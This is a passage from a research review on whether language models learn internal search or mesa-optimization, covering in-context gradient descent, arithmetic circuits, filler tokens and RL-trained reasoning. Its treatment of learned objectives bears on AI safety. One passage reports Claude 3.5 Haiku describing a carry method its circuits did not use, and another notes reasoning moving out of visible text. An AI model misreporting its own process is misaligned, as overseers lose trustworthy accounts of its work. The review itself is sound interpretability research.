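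Adding layers helped much less than latent lookahead, which reuses the same layers and trains them to predict later cells. With ordinary training, accuracy on the small Sudoku puzzles rose from 78% with 2 layers to 82.4% with 16, then fell to 80% with 32. A two-layer model with latent lookahead reached 89% when it ran its layers 15 times, which takes about as much computation as a 30-layer model. The comparison may be unfair to the deep models, though, because 1,800 training puzzles are very few for a 32-layer network.

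Noci and colleagues interpret the latent positions as exploring several continuations. They converted the activations at these positions into probabilities for the digits 1 to 4. As the model took more latent steps, the probabilities at the first position shifted toward one digit, while some other positions remained split between two. This pattern is compatible with search, but a model that gradually ruled out digits by applying the rules of Sudoku would also produce it. The researchers didn't change the probability of one candidate to see whether the model would reconsider the others.

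Adding the method to pretrained language models had little effect. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fine-tuned with it scored 39.0% on grade-school math problems with four latent steps and 37.9% with six, compared with 38.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't improve at Sudoku. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already have learned some implicit lookahead, but also say that such models seem to struggle to learn the new behavior. Their results, from one training run per setting, don't distinguish between these explanations.

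### Gradient descent in a forward pass

Some researchers studying in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same, explicitly claim to have found mesa-optimizers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave small transformers N pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, all generated by the same linear rule, and asked for the output for a new input x. The rule was different in every prompt.

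A standard way to solve this is to start with a guess W for the rule and improve it by gradient descent on the average squared error,

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

If W starts at zero, one step with learning rate η leads to the prediction

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The sum weights each example's output by how well its input matches the new one. An attention head can compute exactly this kind of sum if it omits the softmax, which normally turns its match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. The sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double the input".

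Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such layer can implement a gradient descent step, and that it learns to do so in training. The trained weights matched those they had derived by hand, apart from a difference in scaling, and the layer behaved like gradient descent even on inputs larger than those in training. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step.

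In those experiments, training directly rewarded the models for learning from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used next-token prediction instead. Each "token" was a vector of numbers sₜ, and a hidden rule produced each vector from earlier ones. The proposed internal objective at time t is

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖², summed over k from 1 to t − 1

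where Φ is the network's current estimate of the rule. In trained transformers, the first layer combined neighboring vectors into pairs, which the later layers would need as examples. Probes could read the coming vector more accurately from deeper layers, and networks with k attention layers predicted about as well as k steps of the optimizer that the researchers had derived. Depth matters here much as Hubinger suggested on AXRP, because each layer can improve on the previous layer's estimate.

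Gradient descent counts as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, so a network that runs it is arguably a mesa-optimizer. But it is a stretch to call the objective, L, "explicitly represented", because the network never needs to compute its value. The one-layer formula is a weighted sum of the examples, which can be described completely without mentioning the objective. The case is stronger for deeper networks, where successive layers keep reducing the same error. Even these networks improve a single estimate, so they don't search by comparing candidates. They also optimize only the fit to data in the prompt, not an outcome in the world.

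Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to pretrained language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent? (2023)* addresses this question. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues said their findings were restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. The match was also worse when they used softmax attention and other standard components. The 2023 experiments included standard transformers, but the sequences were still synthetic, and sentences don't follow a simple numerical rule that a model could estimate by least squares.

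A rival explanation is the induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier passage similar to the current one and predicts whatever came next there. Induction heads need no internal objective, and researchers have linked them to in-context learning in models trained on natural language. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that simple matching couldn't account for their results, because matching gets worse as the vectors gain dimensions, while least squares hardly does. This rules out matching as the full explanation for their synthetic tasks, but not for language. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models (2024)* accepts that transformers can perform mesa-optimization on simple learning tasks, treats its role in language modeling as an open question, and calls for more rigorous ways to tell it apart from other forms of in-context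 learning.

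## Arithmetic without written steps

Search is much less useful for arithmetic than for the graph puzzles given to small transformers, because schoolbook methods lead straight to the answer without comparing alternatives. A model could get better at arithmetic by memorizing more problems, learning a general procedure, or collecting partial rules that each narrow down the answer. Memorized problems don't help with new ones, but a general procedure or partial rules could make a model steadily more accurate without any search.

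### A vote among partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models do arithmetic: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 2021). They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. These models treat each such number as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

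Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the middle and later layers then compute the answer there. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe could read the correct answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. If we ignore its effects on later layers, the neurons' contribution to the score of a possible answer r is

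score(r) = Σ aₙwₙ(r)

where aₙ is how active neuron n is on this problem and wₙ(r) is how strongly it promotes r.

The researchers patched neurons individually and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate answers. They plotted the activity of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers and checked which answers it promoted. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded when the result was a multiple of 8, when its tens digit was 6, or when one of the two numbers left a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

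As an illustration, take 127 + 131 and suppose that three rules apply. The first promotes every number from 240 to 270, because the two inputs are both around 130. The second promotes numbers ending in 8, because the inputs end in 7 and 1. The third promotes multiples of 3, because the inputs leave remainders of 1 and 2. If each rule adds one point, the scores are:

| Possible answer | 240 to 270 | Ends in 8 | Multiple of 3 | Score |
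|---|---|---|---|---|
| 258 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 248 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 255 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 228 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 131 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule promotes many wrong answers, but only 258 gets all three points. The rules can apply in any order, and none depends on another's result. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

### Removing the rules

The researchers sorted the important neurons by the kind of rule they followed, then removed one kind at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other problems. The fall might be only partial because other rules can still lead to the answer. In the example, 248, 258 and 268 tie without the multiple-of-3 rule, but a fourth rule that promotes numbers with a 5 in the tens place would still pick out 258.

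In a second test, they chose which neurons to remove for each problem separately, based only on which neurons' rules fitted the problem's numbers and answer. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

Having more rules doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but together those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. A model could therefore improve just by changing the strength of its existing rules.

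The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, but they devised the categories after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this builds in human bias. Naming the rule also doesn't explain how a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 gets some information about the result before the model has produced it.

### More parameters and more training

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has more layers than the 8-billion-parameter version, was more accurate at multiplication (99%, compared with 84%) and slightly more accurate at subtraction. The two models were equally accurate at addition, and the larger one was less accurate at division (73%, compared with 92%). The researchers suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated bag of heuristics, because removing neurons had a stronger effect in it than in Pythia and GPT-J. They didn't trace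 how the heuristics differ between the two Llama models.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, which increases data and compute while the number of parameters stays the same. The model gradually built up its final heuristics between steps 23,000 and 143,000. At the earlier checkpoints, neurons that already followed their final rules accounted on average for 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Removing the matching neurons damaged accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that this mechanism had replaced an earlier, different one. In the terms of the 2019 toy model, the extra training seems to have gone into tuning.

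### Approximate size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found a smaller set of rules when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their attribution graph, the calculation splits into two paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activating a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

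When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but that method did not appear in the graph.

The last-digit rule amounts to an entry in a memorized addition table, but the model also uses it outside plain sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can work out that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A heuristic can therefore be reused in different settings, so correct answers in an unfamiliar setting don't show that a model has anything more elaborate.

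### Numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more unified procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first two are models that Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They argue that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. Each dial with period T contributes two values,

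cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Including the number's size, there are nine values. They form a generalized helix because the position on each dial goes around as the number increases.

The model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving nine places forward from 6 gives 5, the last digit of the sum. On the dial with period 100, the same operation gives 95, but a small error in the angle could change the result to 94 or 96. The dials with shorter periods help correct such errors.

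The researchers tested the helix by patching: they ran GPT-J on one sum, then replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2 on average. Patching in the whole activation raised it by 8.3, and patching in a general-purpose statistical summary raised it by 6.1. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

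In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, in which two helices become one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. According to the paper, the clock may be one of several methods a model combines, and models of other sizes may learn different ones.

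The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums with a particular remainder after division by 5 is a heuristic in one account and reads the dial with period 5 in the other. The dials could also explain how a neuron gets advance information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that similar periodic features reported by other researchers were only part of a more complex mechanism.

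*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds a different kind of structure, with separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, in a wide range of models. It concludes that language models do more than apply heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. It is also unclear how far any of these mechanisms extends beyond plain sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) asks whether the same heuristic neurons also handle word problems and code. It cites earlier work in which a set of attention connections carried the numbers in plain sums but failed on both word problems and code.

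Neither account describes a search. The clock method computes the sum directly from the two numbers. The bag of heuristics raises the scores of many answers at once, but no step checks whether a candidate such as 248 equals 127 + 131.

### What wrong answers reveal

Errors can help identify the heuristic a model uses. A model that writes a sum one digit at a time starts on the left, where the correct digit may depend on a carry from digits further right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models account for this carry by looking only one digit ahead.

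The hundreds and tens digits are enough to find the first digit of 347 + 225. The tens digits add up to 6, so there is no carry into the hundreds and the answer starts with 5. In 347 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The answer is 602, but a model that ignores the units can't determine whether the first digit is 5 or 6.

With two random three-digit numbers, this happens in one case out of ten. With four numbers, the units can carry up to 3, so the tens are ambiguous whenever their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which is three cases out of ten. Baeumel and colleagues found that the models failed on just the problems where looking one digit ahead isn't enough. There is no reason to expect a search for the correct sum to fail in this pattern.

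### Four-digit multiplication

Recent models can do much harder arithmetic without writing out steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and 1,000 problems with five to seven nested operations. After seeing ten solved examples, the models had to answer immediately. In a second condition, the researchers put filler between each question and its answer, as Greenblatt had done. Their filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

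The table lists eight of the models alphabetically and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Multiplication | With filler | Nested operations | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.8 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 | 77.9 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 97.0 | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
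| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 99.2 | 18.9 | 16.0 |

Across the 13 models, accuracy without filler ranged from 31.5% to 99.3% on multiplication and from 11.0% to 99.8% on nested operations. Nine models scored higher on multiplication with filler, although Gemini's one-point gain could be due to chance. Skill at one task didn't guarantee skill at the other, since Qwen3.5-397B got nearly every multiplication problem right but failed four out of five nested ones.

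Baherwani and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models, because they accessed the models through outside providers and couldn't control how each provider ran them. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through a provider, but 90.6% when they ran it themselves. That difference is larger than almost every gain from filler on this task.

They also couldn't insert filler directly into the replies of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which may have affected which answers counted. A related experiment in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler before solving systems of equations, and it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when the filler was counting. If the model wrote filler more often on easy problems, part of that gain would come from leaving out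 the hard ones.

Even a real gain from filler tokens doesn't show what the model does with them. In one test without solved examples, Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B from reading anything before the filler, including the question, at the filler positions. The filler still improved its multiplication, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd, and filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model needs only the last digit of each factor and doesn't have to calculate the product. The researchers nevertheless describe this as computing a property of an answer the model hasn't yet produced.

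After reinforcement learning on problems with filler, Qwen3-235B was more likely to get at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but hardly more likely to succeed on a single attempt. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler allows internal search, in which a model explores several candidate answers within a forward pass. They say they have no direct evidence for this and that more varied answers across attempts would be enough to explain the result.

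### What accuracy leaves open

GPT-5.5 can't plausibly be recalling these products. There are about 40 million different pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that relied on stored answers would need the products of nearly all of them to get 98.5% of a random sample right. Ordinary text contains far fewer of these products than that.

Two paths like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku wouldn't be enough either. The approximate sizes of the factors give the first digits of a product, and their last digits give its last digit, but the middle digits depend on almost every digit of both factors. GPT-5.5 must have either a much richer set of rules or something closer to a full multiplication procedure. We can't tell from its score which it has, and neither requires search. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 97% on addition with what Nikankin and colleagues describe as heuristics, so a model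 with high accuracy may still be relying on them.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the numbers and the wording of the prompt. GPT-J got 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' test and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt. As a model approaches a perfect score, it makes too few mistakes for researchers to find the kind of error pattern that revealed the one-digit lookahead.

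The circuits that researchers have found in small models may not exist in GPT-5.5. Nikankin and colleagues studied models with at most 70 billion parameters that hadn't been fine-tuned on arithmetic, and tested them only on numbers that fit in one token. They note that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's size or training data, and its later training could have strengthened rules it had already learned or taught it a different procedure. The formal limits on a single forward pass don't rule out either possibility for problems this short.

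Qwen3.5-397B would be a better model to examine, because it multiplies almost as accurately and its weights are public. Researchers could patch its neurons on four-digit problems and see whether the same kinds of rules appear. They could look for internal search by asking it to factor numbers instead. The obvious way to factor a number is to try possible divisors, so a model that can compare candidates internally could use that ability here.

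## Search in written reasoning

A model that factors a number in one forward pass must fit any trial division into a fixed number of layers. If the model can write before it answers, it can try 7, note that 7 fails, and go on to 11 and 13. Each result stays in the text, where later passes can use it. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of stored state to favor search.

### A written token as stored state

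Within a network, information moves only upward through the layers. When processing a later token, the model can use activations from earlier tokens, but a result from layer 30 still can't reach layer 5. If the model writes the result down, software adds the new token to the input, and the next forward pass starts again at the first layer. In principle, a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run 32,000 layers in sequence. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, but a model can spread a longer result over many tokens.

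Writing out steps lets a transformer get past the depth limit of a single pass. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that writes T tokens can carry out up to T sequential computations, however few layers it has. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, or about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000. On standard assumptions, such a transformer still can't decide in general whether one node of a directed graph leads to another. The gain is larger if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length.

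These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, but training may not find those parameters. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) comes closer to testing the 2019 claim. The researchers trained five variants of one small GPT-like model on an extended version of ProsQA, the graph puzzle that Noci and colleagues used. The variants differed in how they could store intermediate results. Those that answered directly or had only meaningless pause tokens relied on shortcuts in the graph's local structure and did badly on problems outside the range of their training. Two variants that passed activations from one step to the next learned to expand the set of reachable nodes at each step, a method that also worked on longer routes.

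This is good evidence that state can favor a search procedure, although this procedure, like the one Saparov and colleagues found, doesn't compare scores. But state wasn't sufficient, because the variant trained on written step-by-step proofs could also store its results, as text, and it relied on shortcuts too.

### When written steps help

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) measured the benefit of written steps for three models on five ordinary tests: grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and short Python programs (HumanEval). Each model answered 800 questions per test, or 164 for programming, once directly and once after writing out its steps. Direct answers could use only 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of correct answers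 without and with written steps.

| Test | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps helped a lot in math but hardly at all on knowledge and science questions, where Kurtulush had wrongly predicted they would do harm. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy without written steps fell from 54% on one-step problems to 7% on problems with seven or more steps, though only 14 problems were that long. With written steps, its accuracy stayed above 90% at every length. When the names and numbers in the problems were changed, a gap of 60 to 65 points between accuracy with and without written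 steps remained in every model, so memorized answers can't explain the gap.

The larger Qwen model has 64 layers, compared with 28 in the smaller one. It scored 17 points higher on GSM8K when the models answered directly, but only 3 points higher when they wrote out their steps. The gap narrowed partly because both models scored close to 100% with written steps.

The programming results seem to show that written steps hurt small models and help large ones. Kurtulush doesn't explain why the 7-billion-parameter model lost 28.7 points. The data also contain an error, because the study reports that the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of the programs directly, while its breakdown by difficulty implies about 16%. I would put little weight on the apparent effect of size.

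Kurtulush also points out that writing out steps uses more computation, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that computation from the benefit of storing results. Most of these problems also don't need search. A sum worked out line by line wouldn't meet the 2019 definition of search, although *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning in general as search through intermediate states.

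### Rewarding only the answer

The evidence for search comes mainly from models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential example, R1-Zero, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained from a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek showed the model no examples of good reasoning and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

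For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Training then compared each attempt's reward r with those of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so that reward doesn't favor any attempt over another. This method can therefore teach a model to solve a problem reliably only if the model already solves it occasionally.

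On AIME, an American high-school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. In one example, an intermediate version solving an equation with nested square roots wrote "Wait, wait" and called this an "aha moment", then went back to the original equation.

The researchers measured such behavior by counting ten words that three experts had chosen, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. This measure is crude because longer responses contain more of most words and "but" does not always introduce a correction.

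### Four behaviors in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a better task and a better measure. The task was Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Players usually have to try several combinations, and anyone can check whether a result equals the target.

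Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified four behaviors in the written reasoning: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting a subgoal, and working backward from the target. Two 3-billion-parameter models then received the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviors more often from the start, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking.

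To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with the right behaviors but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

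### The same training at different sizes

DeepSeek's researchers concluded that how well reinforcement learning works on a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their responses became longer but repetitive. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

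But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a counterexample. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the version tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently benefit from reinforcement learning if its earlier training suits the task.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applying the same recipe to ten base models with about 8,000 math problems for each. The results for the general Qwen-2.5 models are below, in percent. The average covers six math tests, and the AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts.

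| Parameters | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| 14 billion | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| 32 billion | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

The average gain was 14 to 18 points in models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, with no trend by size. On AIME, the hardest test, the gain was much larger in the bigger models, though it did not rise with every increase in size. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, as one would expect if training works only when the base model sometimes solves a problem by chance.

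GPT-4o labeled behaviors similar to those in the Countdown study. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half. In the Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, these behaviors were common from the start and barely changed, but accuracy still rose by 15 and 16 points, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also began to check their work much more often, so the increase doesn't require a very large model.

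Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of base models supports the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B showed the behaviors more often overall than Llama-3.2-3B, but it still rarely backtracked. Qwen-2.5-3B outdid both. Size helps within a family, but families differ more from each other, probably because of what their training text contained. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of math text rich in these behaviors, the small Llama model too caught up with Qwen.

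*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that, after the same training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote longer responses and scored consistently higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. The result is consistent with an effect of size, but the larger model may have been better before the training.

### Learning from a larger model

A small model can also learn written reasoning by copying it, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, without using reinforcement learning on them. A distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. Even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5%, though it started from a version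 of Qwen specialized in math.

This result separates two senses of "capacity", the ability to represent a procedure and the ability to find it. The 7-billion-parameter model is large enough to carry out reasoning that a model over four times its size did not find on its own. In these experiments, size seems to matter more for finding a good procedure than for representing it, which is another instance of the reachability problem.

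However, models trained to copy reasoning may not learn when to use it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models distilled from a mixture of straightforward and backtracking solutions. Which style the models used depended on irrelevant wording rather than the structure of the problem. They backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped.

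### Why wrong answers contain more backtracking

Responses with more backtracking are usually less accurate, even if backtracking helps models learn. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models attempt each of about 500 math and science questions 16 times. A language model labeled each passage as progress or review, agreeing with human labels 90% of the time. Another model turned each response into a graph and marked the abandoned steps.

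Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In most models, attempts with more review were less accurate, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in math. In all ten models, attempts with a larger share of abandoned steps were less accurate. *AbductionBench* (2026) found more backtracking midway through incorrect responses than correct ones across eight models. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), failed responses averaged 1.03 harmful switches back and forth, compared with 0.2 in successful ones.

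These results are compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, because backtracking can help a model find the right answer and still be more common in failed attempts. A model that picks the right approach first has no need to backtrack, so the amount of backtracking in a response partly measures how badly the attempt is going.

Failed attempts themselves also do some harm. When Feng and colleagues deleted the failed branches from incorrect responses, accuracy rose substantially. Unlike a conventional search program, which can discard a branch completely, a language model keeps its abandoned work in the text, where it affects what the model writes next. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) builds its theory of written reasoning around this effect, treating each attempt as conditioned on the failures before it.

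### Whether the text produces the answer

Feng and colleagues' deletions are causal evidence that the written steps influence the answer, but a model could still settle on its answer early and write most of the reasoning afterward. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested this on problems with several valid solutions. The researchers cut each response at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. If the model had settled on a solution before a cut, the continuations from that cut should reach the same solution.

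The typical response reached 90% commitment to its final solution only 40% to 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the set of problems. Commitment jumped when the model first wrote down a trial value. The study covered only 24 problems per model, and the paper states that it doesn't establish how the models compute their answers. But the results make it unlikely that the reasoning merely justified a solution fixed at the start.

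Filler text with no content can improve some models' arithmetic, so writing out reasoning may help partly because it gives the model more computation. In Countdown, the placeholder control suggests that the content of the writing matters more than the extra computation.

### Learned search or borrowed text

Whether this evidence supports the 2019 prediction depends on what we count as the system. If the system is a single forward pass, the trying and rejecting happen outside it, and we can infer little about internal search. If the system is the model together with the text it has written, a Countdown response comes close to the definition, because the model writes candidate expressions, compares their results with a target, and ends with one that matches.

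It is reasonable here to count the written reasoning as part of the learned algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues treat saved results that way in their argument about state, and R1-Zero's training rewarded the whole response according to its final answer. But the objective in Countdown comes from the prompt, so such experiments don't show that a model has acquired an objective of its own, which is what made mesa-optimizers a safety concern.

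The other reading is that these models imitate people solving problems. Math text on the web occasionally contains checking and backtracking, and Llama learned the habit equally well from examples with wrong answers and examples with correct ones. The distilled models that backtrack in response to irrelevant wording also seem to be imitating. But a model that copies a method can still be searching, just as a student is when they use trial and error learned from a textbook. Reinforcement learning kept checking and backtracking in Countdown because they led to more correct answers. Mistral-Small-24B eventually solved more problems in one attempt than its base model did in eight, so training also did more than make existing answers more frequent.

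I think the wider system learns to search, which moderately supports the prediction about state. The support for the prediction about size is weaker, because a small model can make up much of the difference by training on suitable text or copying a larger model.

Neither reading explains what happens within each forward pass, which has to produce 30 − 25 as a first move and determine when an approach has failed. Heuristics could do both, as they do in many chess programs, where they guide an explicit search. Part of the process may also disappear from the text. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote that a result was "too high". Later it listed successive attempts without comment until it found a solution, so the comparison with the target must have moved into the forward pass.

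That comparison is a good place to look for a represented objective. Researchers could change the model's internal representation of the target partway through a response and see whether the model starts rejecting results it would otherwise have accepted. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) introduces a suitable task, ChainSearch, in which the written steps mark each return to an earlier state. Researchers can use it to test whether a model's activations represent the direction of the search and the correctness of the current path.
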